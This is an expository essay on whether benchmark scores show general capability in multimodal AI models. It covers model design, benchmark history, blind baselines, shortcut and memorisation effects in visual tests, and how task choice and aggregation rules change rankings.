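# Whether benchmark scores show general capability in multimodal AI models

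## Multimodal models, their benchmarks, and the inference from scores to general ability

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is an AI system that has a language model at its core and also takes in images, video, audio or 3D data. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. Some MLLMs also produce these kinds of data. Each kind of data, including text, is called a *modality*. Developers compare MLLMs by testing them on large sets of questions and publishing the scores. Readers commonly infer that a model that leads on many tests is more capable in general.

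Some researchers go further and treat rising scores as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches humans across the range of cognitive tasks. *A survey on multimodal large language models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the new abilities of MLLMs as a possible path to AGI. *Generalist Multimodal AI* (Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) mentions a conjecture that models of this kind may be a necessary step toward it. *On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asks whether higher performance across tasks indicates a stronger model and brings human-level AI closer. It says the answer is less simple than it looks, and introduces a grading framework, General-Level, in response. The question combines several assumptions, which are easier to examine once the models and tests have been described.

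### How the models work

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. It writes an answer by predicting one token at a time. A photograph contains no tokens, so an MLLM has to convert it into a form its language model can process alongside text.

Yin and colleagues describe a typical MLLM as having an encoder, a connector and a language model. They liken the encoder to eyes or ears and the language model to a brain. Suppose a user uploads a photo of some apples and asks how many there are. The encoder divides the photo into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. The connector, often a small neural network, converts those lists into the same format as word embeddings. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and outputs "four".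 For sound, Munikoti and colleagues describe a pipeline that first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment, and cuts it into short frames for the encoder.

*From Mirage to Grounding* (2026), a paper on turning circuit diagrams into code, gives the calculation in one line:

$$p(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid v, q) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(a_k \mid v, q, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$$

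Here $v$ is the image, $q$ is the text of the request, and $a_k$ is the token at position $k$ of an answer $n$ tokens long. The model's learned parameters determine the probability of each token given the image, the request and the preceding tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities. Without $v$, the model would be an ordinary language model.

The language model is usually by far the largest part. Yin and colleagues report that in Qwen-VL, an early Chinese MLLM, the language model has 7.7 billion parameters, the image encoder 1.9 billion, and the connector about 0.08 billion. Developers often start with an existing encoder and language model, freeze both, and train only the connector on captioned pictures. They then train the system further to follow instructions. Other developers drop the connector and train the vision and language parts together from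 the start. *From Mirage to Grounding* calls these models "native" and includes Gemini and GPT-4o among them.

Many MLLMs accept several modalities but output only text. For example, Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* page, for a model released in April 2026, lists text, documents and images as inputs and only text as output. To produce images or speech, a model also needs a *decoder*, which turns its internal numbers into pixels or sound. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts image-producing designs into three families. In the first, the model predicts image tokens one after another, as it would words; *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes how a separate network then decodes these tokens into an image. The second uses a single network for text and images but generates images by diffusion,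 which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In the third, an MLLM processes the request and passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion model, which generates the image.

Speech generation works similarly. Ming-Omni, one of the models in *SonicBench* (2026), has an audio decoder for speech and another module for images. Elsewhere, separate products do this work. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, for example, has a separate group for image, music and video generation models, including Lyria for music and Veo for video.

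### Tasks, benchmarks and metrics

In a *comprehension task*, the model interprets its input. In a simple example from *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), the model is given a picture and the question "How many apples are there in the image?" and chooses between 4, 3, 2 and 1. Researchers call this format visual question answering, and the mathematical text *Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as its example of what an MLLM does. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023) orders visual tasks from coarse to fine, starting with those about a whole image, such as captioning, then those about a region, such as locating an object, and finally those that label individual pixels.

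In a *generation task*, the model instead receives a description, such as "four apples on a wooden table", and must produce the picture. The output can also be a video, a sound or a 3D object. Many different pictures could fit the description, whereas the apple question has one right answer, so a tester must decide how to judge the picture.

A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of such tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different people can test different models in the same way. The scoring rule is called the *metric*, and the choice of metric can change a score considerably. Liu and colleagues put each multiple-choice question to the model several times with the options in a different order, and give credit only if the model is right every time. In their apple example, the model picks the right number in three of the four rounds, so it gets no credit for the question, although its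 average accuracy over the rounds is 75%.

Metrics also differ in scale and in whether a higher or lower number is better. Google's model card for the Gemma 4 family reports that one model scored 76.9% on MMMU Pro, an exam with pictures where higher is better. The card also reports that the same model scored 0.131 on OmniDocBench, a test of reading documents. That score is an edit distance, which measures how much the model's output would have to change to be correct, so lower is better.

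*On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, 2025), a set of slides for a talk on General-Level, defines a *generalist* as one model that handles many tasks, usually with a language model at its core, and takes requests in ordinary language. Examples include GPT-4o, Gemini and the open model LLaVA. A *specialist* does one task, typically after training on that task's own data, and is often smaller. Fei's examples include SAM, which cuts objects out of images; SDXL, which draws pictures from text; and WaveNet, which synthesises speech.

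*OFASys* (2022) compares fifteen specialist models, one per task and each with 186 million parameters, with a single generalist of 270 million parameters that handles all fifteen tasks. Together, the specialists have about 2.8 billion parameters, roughly ten times as many as the generalist.

### From recognition to exams to agents

The first large tests of machine vision required models to identify what was in a picture. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) dates this period from about 2009 to 2015 and sums it up with the question "Is there a cat in this image?" The central benchmark was ImageNet, a database that grew to over 14 million labelled photographs. An annual contest used 1,000 of its categories and counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet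 cut the error rate to 15.3%, 10.8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's, and started the modern wave of deep learning.

From about 2015, benchmark questions were written as sentences. The VQA benchmark paired more than 200,000 images with some 760,000 questions written by people, such as "What color are the cat's eyes?", and collected ten human answers to each question. A model's answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten people had given it, and partial marks below that. GQA later used questions built from explicit steps. To say what color the sofa on the left is, for example, a model has to find the sofas, pick out the one on the left, and identify its color. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe this history as a contest between test-makers and models, in which each new benchmark addresses a weakness that high scores on the previous one had hidden.

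MLLMs could attempt nearly any question about a picture, so the tests of 2023 covered a wider range of questions. MMBench has 3,217 multiple-choice questions on twenty abilities, from locating objects to social reasoning, with at least 125 questions for each. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) built a harder benchmark, *MMMU*, after noting that a model called CogVLM already scored 85% on a later version of VQA and that most multimodal benchmarks still covered everyday matters. Its 11,500 questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, and the images include diagrams, sheet music and chemical structures. GPT-4V, then one of the strongest models, got 55.7% right. Ninety final-year college students, each working in their own subject with textbooks allowed, scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on a 900-question portion.

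Those figures are now out of date. At the end of 2025, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj were already reporting that models such as Gemini 3 Pro were rapidly saturating the reasoning benchmarks, and the Gemma 4 score of 76.9% is on a harder revision of MMMU. Exam-style benchmarks have also spread to other modalities. Video-MME, for example, has 2,700 questions about 900 videos that are up to an hour long.

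Recent work has turned to *agents*, models that act over many steps to search, call other software, play a game or control a robot. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests planning, physical common sense, tool use and the choice of actions as well as perception. GPT-5, the strongest general-purpose model it tested, struggled with cooperative games and questions about 3D space. *Omni-DeepSearch* (2026) tests models on searches that begin from a piece of audio.

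Older kinds of test are still used alongside these. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a September model report with "agents" in its title, cites separate benchmarks for spoken language, music, charts, very long videos and mathematics with pictures. A developer releasing a model today therefore has dozens of scores to publish.

### Five premises between a score and general ability

Tessera is an invented model used here as an example. Its developer publishes five scores out of 100: 94 for counting objects in photographs, 90 for reading charts, 91 on a college exam with diagrams, 85 for answering questions about recorded speech, and 80 for drawing pictures from instructions. The average is 88, and the nearest rival averages 83. The developer calls Tessera the most generally capable multimodal model so far and a step toward human-level AI. The argument from the scores to that conclusion depends on five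 premises.

1. **A score reflects the ability the task names.** All the counting test records is that Tessera's answers agreed with the answer key 94% of the time. The first premise turns this into a claim about Tessera: it can look at a photograph and count what is there. If so, it should also manage with photographs that have never appeared in any test.

2. **The tasks cover the abilities that matter.** So far Tessera has five abilities, and the word "generally" in the announcement reaches well past five. Nobody tested whether Tessera can follow one person through a crowded video, or judge if a stack of boxes is about to fall. The second premise makes the five tests a fair sample of everything a multimodal model ought to be able to do.

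3. **The scores combine into one meaningful number.** Averaging treats a point on drawing as worth the same as a point on chart reading. It also hides the possibility that the rival is better with speech. Given this premise, the five-point gap between 88 and 83 is a fact about how capable the two models are, and "most capable" has a definite sense.

4. **Strength across tasks comes from a shared ability.** Tessera might satisfy the first three premises and still be five good tools in one box, each the product of its own training data. The fourth premise offers an explanation of the high average: something common to all five tasks makes Tessera good at them. That supports a prediction. Give both models a job that neither has trained for, say working out a knitting pattern from a diagram, and Tessera should do better there as well.

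5. **Enough of that ability amounts to human-level AI.** Everything up to this point compares one model with another. The fifth premise places human beings on the same scale and holds that a model which climbs far enough will reach them. Yue and colleagues keep this step apart from the others in presenting MMMU. They think an AI at the level of skilled adults would have to do well on their exam, but they do not take doing well as sufficient proof of that level.

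The same premises apply when scores rise. If Tessera's successor gets 97 for counting, the first premise implies that its counting has improved. The third and fourth imply that its overall standing and the shared ability behind it have improved too. The fifth then implies that human-level AI is a little nearer.

Most people who use benchmark scores don't need all five premises. A company that wants software to read its charts can choose Tessera using only the first premise, applied to one test. Anyone who ranks models by their average scores and calls the top one the most capable overall relies on the first three. Expecting that model to handle unfamiliar work also requires the fourth, and the announcement's statement about human-level AI depends on all five.

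## Whether a score on a visual test shows that the model can see

Under the first premise, Tessera's score of 94% for counting shows that it can count what is in a photograph. A tester can easily check this by removing the photographs and asking the same questions again. If the test measures sight, the score should fall to the level of guessing, but on many published tests it stays well above that.

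### How a blind baseline works

Researchers call a model's score without images a *blind baseline*. To measure it, a tester runs the model normally, then removes the images or replaces them with plain grey ones and repeats the same questions and answer options. The tester compares both scores with chance, the score expected from random guessing.

Suppose each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and a model scores 45% without the images and 65% with them. Guessing accounts for 25 of the 65 points, the text for another 20, and the images for the last 20. The images therefore account for less than a third of the published score and half of the model's gain over chance.

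Dividing 45 by 65 would suggest that the model keeps 69% of its performance without images. That exaggerates the problem, because a model that knew nothing at all would still keep its 25 points. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a paper on training models to look, subtracts chance from both scores first:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{blind} - \text{chance}}{\text{with image} - \text{chance}} = \frac{45 - 25}{65 - 25} = 0.5$$

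The same idea can be used to estimate how many questions the model solves. If a model solves a share $k$ of them and picks at random on the rest, its score is $k + (1-k)/4$. A score of 45% then means that it solves about 27% of the questions, and a score of 65% means about 53%. So out of 100 questions, the model can solve roughly 27 from the text alone and another 27 once it has the picture.

When a model answers a question correctly without the image, the question can be answered without looking, so a correct answer to it is no evidence that a model can see. The model may still use the image when it has one. Scores without images can also be too low a baseline, because some models refuse to answer when the image is missing and score below chance. This makes the test seem to depend on the images more than it does.

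Testers can remove other parts of a question too. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes four runs of each item: the full question, the image with the question hidden, the text with no image, and the answer options alone. For questions about several images, *ASTERISM* (2026) adds runs that keep one image at a time. One discarded item shows the Marina Bay Sands hotel in one photograph and the Merlion statue in another. Either landmark is enough to answer "Singapore", so a correct answer can't show that a model combined the two.

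### The first repairs: MMStar and MMMU-Pro

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested models on six popular image benchmarks without showing them the images. Gemini Pro, working from text alone, got 42.9% on MMMU, the college exam with pictures, where random choice gets 22.1%. Some questions in these benchmarks contained their own answers, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Others needed only general knowledge, such as one that asked for the capital of Nebraska. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of science questions, at least six of eight language models chose the right answer without a picture.

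The paper also introduced two measures. *Multimodal gain* is the score with images minus the blind score. *Multimodal leakage* is the blind score minus the score of the system's underlying language model, or zero if that is negative. For Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model, the underlying language model scored 25.7% on MMMU, while the finished system scored 43.6% blind and 44.8% with images. Its multimodal gain is therefore 1.2 points and its leakage 17.9. The paper interprets the leakage as a sign that the training data included test questions. Some of the leakage probably comes instead from the language model refusing questions or answering in the wrong format, since it scored 35.1% when the testers gave it two worked examples, which make both problems less likely.

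To build a better test, the researchers had eight language models attempt 22,401 existing questions without the images and kept those that at most two models got right. Three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607 questions to form a new benchmark, MMStar. Text-only models scored within a few points of chance on it. GPT-4V scored 57.1%, of which 43.6 points came from the images.

A few months later, the MMMU team revised its test in *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). They removed questions that at least three of four language models could usually answer without seeing the images, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and added a version in which the whole question appears inside a screenshot or photo. Scores fell by 16.8 to 26.9 points, which Yue and colleagues took as evidence that the new test blocks shortcuts and guessing.

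The drop is a poor measure of how much shortcuts had inflated the old scores, because the three changes do different things. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the original exam and 64.7% on the filtered questions with the old options, so filtering lowered its score by about 4 points. The extra options lowered it by another 10.7 points, but they also halved the score expected from random guessing. Corrected for guessing with the formula above, the share of questions GPT-4o solved fell only from about 53% to 47%. The screenshots lowered the score by a further 4.3 points, but they make the task harder even for a model that was already using the images.

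### Stronger models, and tests that teach their own answers

Blind scores have risen since then. *MMGist* (2026) tested five recent models on several benchmarks with the images removed. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

A blind run measures only what a model can already answer without the images. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured what a model could learn to answer from patterns in the test itself. They split the test into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers from four, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been held out once. Since the model never saw an image, any improvement over the untrained model must come from patterns that run through the test.

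On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about videos of rooms, this training raised the blind score from 24.7 to 42.7. On CV-Bench, which includes questions about which object is nearer, the blind score rose by 13.1 points. Researchers generate both tests largely from templates, and the answers are lopsided. More than half the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench, books are the nearer object in 60 of the 64 questions that involve them. A model that always answered "2" could do quite well on such a counting test, and its developer would report that it can count.

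On MMMU, by contrast, training on the benchmark's other questions changed the blind score by less than a point, although GPT-4o can answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from what models already know, but they add that a stronger probe might find patterns theirs missed.

Training on questions similar to a test's can raise a model's score, even if none of them come from the test itself. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but were about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, which alone would suggest a large improvement in spatial vision, but it also rose by 18.8 points without video.

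### Medical images, and images that were never there

A model may be able to answer questions on a medical test without seeing the scan, because the patient's history often suggests the diagnosis. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on two sets of clinical cases named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM cases, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA cases.

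They then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

Much of GPT-5's success on these questions without the image depended on which wrong answers appeared with the right one, and to some extent on the order of the options. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, exactly chance. Its score with the image rose to 90.9%, since the wrong answers were now easy to rule out. Shuffling the original options also lowered the score without the image, to 32.0%.

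A model's detailed description of an image is weak evidence that it used the image. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The descriptions included licence plate numbers and, for medical questions, tumours and heart attacks. Asadi and colleagues call such an invented image a mirage.

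They went on to give four leading models six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, a figure from which nobody has subtracted chance. With chance removed, the share kept varies widely from test to test:

| Test and model | Chance | Without images | With images | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, GPT-4V | 22.1% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 73% |
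| MedXpertQA (medical exam), GPT-5.1 | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 52% |
| 175 NEJM questions, GPT-5 | 20% | 37.7% | 66.3% | 38% |
| SEED (everyday images), GPT-4V | 24.3% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 9% |

The first and last rows both show results for GPT-4V. Its score depends almost entirely on the images in SEED but hardly at all on those in MMMU, so applying the same correction to every published score would not make the scores measure how well a model can see.

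*Mirage* shows that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA, a very large set of questions about chest X-rays, without seeing the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. The leading models had no such training on ReXVQA, so the result doesn't show that they got their scores the same way.

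The wording of the prompt in a blind run also affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they simply left the image out. Many earlier audits told models to guess, so they may have understated how well models can score without images. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) offer a hypothesis that might explain the difference. They suggest, based on the internal activity of two open models, that a model sometimes answers straight from the text and sometimes forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there.

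### Wording, memory and knowledge

A model can be right without looking for at least three reasons, and they don't damage a score equally.

The model may guess the answer from the wording or the options, as in the examples of the round dirt circle and the books that are nearly always nearer. A score earned this way isn't valid evidence that the model can see, and it is little evidence of ability outside the test. The advantage disappears once the designer varies the answers or replaces the options, as it did for GPT-5 on the 175 medical questions.

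The model may have memorised the item. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so questions and answers can end up in the training data. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a dataset's name raised accuracy, which is consistent with some form of memory for the test. Memorisation does the most harm because a remembered answer doesn't show whether the model can answer even the next question of the same kind. It is also hard to prove from outside, since a high score without the images could, on its own, reflect either remembered answers or clever guesses.

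A model may also answer a visual question correctly because it already knows the answer. Yue and colleagues give the example of a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, an American farmers' organisation, with a question about which group supported it most. A text-only model correctly chose "Western farmers" and explained why. That knowledge would help with new questions about American history, so the score is a sound measure of historical knowledge but not of vision.

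Seeing well also depends partly on prior knowledge. A radiologist who knows which diseases are common reads an X-ray better. This knowledge becomes a problem when a model uses it instead of the image on a test meant to measure whether the model can read the image. A high score on MMMU may be good evidence for a company that wants correct answers to exam questions, but not for one that wants software to notice a fracture that the patient's notes don't mention.

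### A test that people find easy

The studies so far show that scores can overstate how well a model sees, but they don't measure how well models do when a question can't be answered without looking. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of things people infer from a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two others or who in a room is paying least attention. It has 522 tasks, 288 with images and 234 with videos. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts only if it meets every point on a list written by a person. Another AI model marks the answers, and replacing it with models from two other companies didn't change the rankings.

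Twenty human participants scored 93.1%. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%. One task is to judge whether the letter T on a Wal-Mart sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, apparently because the two line up in the flat picture, but the stop sign is not directly below the T.

GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% with the images and videos removed. Guo and colleagues had instructed it not to guess in that run, and Asadi and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction lowers scores when the visual input is missing. The model might score higher without the instruction, but a score near 53.6% would be surprising because most of the tasks aren't multiple choice.

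The human score is somewhat inflated because the team wrote 3,466 tasks and kept only those on which all reviewers agreed, which removed questions that people find ambiguous. No similar filter favoured the models. Still, the gap is almost 40 points, and the tasks show ordinary scenes that require no expertise.

It's less clear what the models lack. Guo and colleagues meant to test inference, and excluded any question that a sharper close-up would settle. Yet they attribute 53% of the failures to perception, such as misjudging size or which way someone is facing, 41% to missing something the scene only implies, and 5% to faulty reasoning. An AI model assigned these labels from the question, the correct answer and the wrong answer, without seeing the picture, so the split is rough. A further experiment partly supports it. On 388 of the tasks, the researchers let models crop, enlarge and re-examine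 the material over many steps. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and the best score was 59.3%. Mistakes about missed details became less common, but mistakes like the one about the letter T, where a model treats overlap in a flat image as alignment in space, hardly changed.

All these scores date from October 2026, and the gap may not last. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored more than 15 points higher. The test shows that leading models could do very well on college exams with pictures and still misread scenes that almost any adult understands.

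### How far better tests solve the problem

Benchmark designers can answer much of this criticism by removing the faulty questions or writing new ones. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses new questions tied closely to their images. Without the images, open models scored 34 to 61 points lower, and no type of question remained largely solvable from text. Brown and colleagues removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict. Their fine-tuned model's score without video dropped from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video dropped only from 57.1 to 48.7. Removing the same number of questions at random didn't widen the gap between the two scores.

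Cleaning a test can also support the claim that a model sees. Asadi and colleagues deleted every MMMU-Pro question that any of three models had answered correctly without the images, which left 428 of 1,730. Gemini 3 Pro, given the images, still got 72.8% of those right, against 81.0% on the full test. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, the same filtering lowered its score from 68.8% to 23.2%, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The MMMU-Pro result is good evidence that the model reads the images in that test, but the MicroVQA result gives very little reason to think that it reads microscope images.

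This kind of filter also deletes many sound questions. If three models each guess at random among four options, at least one will be right on about 58% of the questions, because $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 0.58$. Asadi and colleagues removed 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, and many of those therefore had no shortcut. They say the cleaned scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

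A more basic problem is that a filter becomes outdated as newer models replace the ones used to build it. The language models of 2024 could not answer MMStar's questions from the text alone. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that on 303 of its 1,500 questions, a group of newer models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it. MMMU-Pro had been filtered in a similar way, and in the Stanford study GPT-5.1 answered 829 of its 1,730 questions without the images. As models learn more about the world, they can answer more questions from the text, so designers would have to repeat the filtering with each generation of models.

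Keeping the questions private or constantly replacing them helps prevent models from answering from memory. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe a shift from fixed public test sets towards collections that people keep adding to, or that draw on events after a model's training. But a model can still use the wording of a private question, or knowledge it already has, to answer without the image. The text-only X-ray model had never seen the held-out questions of ReXVQA, but it did well on them because they followed the same patterns as the public ones.

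Changing a test's text can't expose a shortcut in the image. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj note that models trained on ImageNet often relied on texture, and a blind run can't reveal this because removing the image also removes the texture. A better check is to keep the text and change the image so that a different answer becomes correct. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 medical questions, and GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the substitutes. They interpret the drop as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder.

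But the two scores show that GPT-5 used the picture for at least 35% of the questions. A model that ignored the pictures would give the same answer to both versions of a question and be right at most once, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have been right on both versions of at least 35% of the questions.

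## Covering many tasks and combining them into one ranking

Even if each of Tessera's five scores is sound, the second premise holds only if the five tasks are a fair sample of what a multimodal model should be able to do. Pollsters can draw a fair sample of voters from a register, but there is no register of multimodal tasks, so the people who build a test suite must decide what to include. Most have started from a list of skills, a large number of tasks, the control of a robot or a game, or paid work.

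### How test suites choose their tasks

To build MMBench, Liu and colleagues divided cognition into perception and reasoning, split those into six groups and then into twenty abilities, and asked student volunteers to collect questions for each ability. Low scores can therefore be traced to specific weaknesses. But MMBench uses only still images and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't test sound, video or image generation.

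Its twenty abilities may also overlap. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranked the 50 best models separately on each ability. The rankings for reading the emotion in an image and for recognising social relations were very similar, which suggests that the two sets of questions test much the same skill.

*Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva et al., 2025) merges several existing skill lists into one tree of knowledge, perception and reasoning. It uses the tree to classify the 18 Russian-language tasks in its test suite, MERA Multi. Eleven tasks use images, four use audio and three use video. The tree exposes gaps in coverage, including in MERA Multi itself, which has image tasks for expert knowledge but no audio or video ones. All the tasks require text answers, so the suite doesn't test whether models can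 generate images, audio or video.

Other designers aim for a large number of tasks. For *MMT-Bench*, Ying, Meng and colleagues (2024) brainstormed 32 groups of tasks and divided them into 162 subtasks, with 31,325 multiple-choice questions in total. They kept a task only if it tested a basic ability, challenged the models of the day and had publicly available data, which excludes any ability for which nobody had published data.

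The mix of tasks also affects the total score. GeminiProVision, a Google model, scored 61.6% on MMT-Bench overall but 55.1% without visual recognition, its strongest area at 84.7%. These figures imply that visual recognition, one of 32 task groups, has about 22% of the weight in the total score. The model's score would have been noticeably different if all 32 groups had equal weight.

*MEGA-Bench* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is larger, with 505 tasks and 8,186 questions. Sixteen annotators, most with a background in computer science or engineering, wrote the tasks in two rounds, and the organisers checked the balance of subjects between rounds. The organisers included more tasks on perception, knowledge and extracting information, based on their impression of how people use these models. Answers can be numbers, code, map coordinates or stories, so the suite uses 45 metrics. However,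 it has no audio and no tasks in which the model produces a picture. General-Bench, the suite behind General-Level, is larger still, with more than 700 tasks.

Task counts are hard to compare because there is no standard definition of a task. In their comparison of benchmarks, Chen and colleagues count VQA-v2 as one task, although its questions cover almost anything in a photograph. They count MMMU as 30 tasks because its makers divided it by subject.

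None of these suites tests action. *An Open-Source Software Toolkit & Benchmark Suite* (Guruprasad, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does, MultiNet, which was originally 58% control data from robots, games and simulations. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a newer version that combines robot data and a cooperative cooking game with tests of language and vision.

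Testing on that mix of tasks revealed a failure that robot tests alone would not have shown. The robot-control model π0 scored near zero on every language and vision task and tended to repeat the fragment "increa". Its training on actions had destroyed its ability to produce language. Magma, which its developers designed as a generalist, often gave coordinates when it should have given a label.

MultiNet also has limits. The testers compare a model's next move with a recorded one, so no robot actually moves, and in the cooking game a different move that would have worked just as well counts as wrong. They also left out simulators, to keep the robot data real, and MMBench, because others already report it widely.

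The newest approach bases its tasks on paid work. Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA), released in November 2026, has 200 private tasks from ten industries. *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), a launch article from Artificial Analysis, which runs the tests, describes how they work. A model receives files such as architectural drawings or clinical scans and must produce a slide deck, spreadsheet, report or marked-up image. It can run code and search the web, and has up to 250 turns. Another AI model then grades the result against about 70 weighted criteria that experts wrote for each task.

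Claude Fable 5.2 came first on MKA with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 53%. The designers divided the criteria into basic checks that any good model should pass and harder ones that separate strong models, and the published score counts only the harder ones. The score is therefore not the share of jobs completed, and a model could fail a basic check without losing a point, even though that failure might make the work useless to a client. MKA also tests only office work with visual files, so it doesn't cover speech, music or physical action.

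Each suite supports claims about the range of tasks it covers. For example, it is fair to conclude from MKA that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on office work with complicated visual files. The claim that a model is generally capable is much broader, and adding tasks to a suite doesn't by itself support it, because the new tasks come from the same people, data and formats as the rest.

### Whether tests with the same name measure the same thing

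A suite may include a test named after an ability without measuring that ability. Psychologists call this the problem of *construct validity*. One way to check for it is to give the same models several tests meant to measure the same ability and see whether the rankings agree.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings of 37 models on MathVista, MathVision, MathVerse and DynaMath, four benchmarks of mathematics with pictures. The correlations between the rankings were not particularly strong, and MathVista agreed least with the others. A suite that used MathVista for its mathematics score could therefore rank models differently from one that used MathVerse, even though both scores would be labelled mathematical ability. MathVista may agree less because it tests something the others miss or because its scores contain more noise.

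*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more general argument by Freiesleben and Zezulka. They argue that a benchmark result alone shows at most how well a model does on one particular dataset and learning problem, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions that have to be defended.

### Three ways to pick a winner

The third premise is that scores on different tasks can be combined into one meaningful number, called an *aggregate score*. Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tasks, and model B scores 60 on all three. A has the higher mean, but B does better on two of the three tasks, so their ranking depends on how the scores are combined.

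Most leaderboards rank models by their mean score across tasks. Model A has a mean of 63.3 and model B has 60, so A leads. Other leaderboards give one point to the better model on each task, regardless of the size of the gap. B leads under this method because it wins two tasks to one.

Some recent benchmarks use the harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores:

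$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{s_1} + \frac{1}{s_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s_n}}$$

The harmonic mean is $3 / (1/90 + 1/50 + 1/50) = 58.7$ for A and 60 for B, so B leads. It penalises low scores because the effect of one extra point on a task is proportional to $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the task's score. A point gained on one of A's 50s therefore raises its harmonic mean 3.24 times as much as a point gained on its 90.

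Now somebody adds a fourth task that is nearly a copy of the first, and A again scores 90 and B 60.

| Rule | Three tasks: A, B | Leader | With the near-copy: A, B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63.3, 60 | A | 70, 60 | A |
| Tasks won | 1, 2 | B | 2, 2 | tie |
| Harmonic mean | 58.7, 60 | B | 64.3, 60 | A |
| Lowest score | 50, 60 | B | 50, 60 | B |

A's lead on the mean has tripled and B has lost its lead under two of the other rules, although neither model has changed. Only the lowest score is unaffected by copies, but it does not reflect what a model does well.

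Which of these rules is best depends on how the model will be used. Someone who needs a model only for the first task should pick A, regardless of the aggregate scores. For a household robot, where one serious weakness can make the whole machine useless, the harmonic mean or the lowest score makes more sense.

### Weights, missing tasks and near-copies

A plain mean gives every task the same weight. If the first task instead has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest equally, A's weighted mean is $50 + 40w$, while B's is always 60. A leads only if $w$ is more than a quarter. Two people who agree on all the scores will therefore rank the models differently if one gives the first task a fifth of the total weight, which puts B ahead, and the other gives it a third, which puts A ahead.

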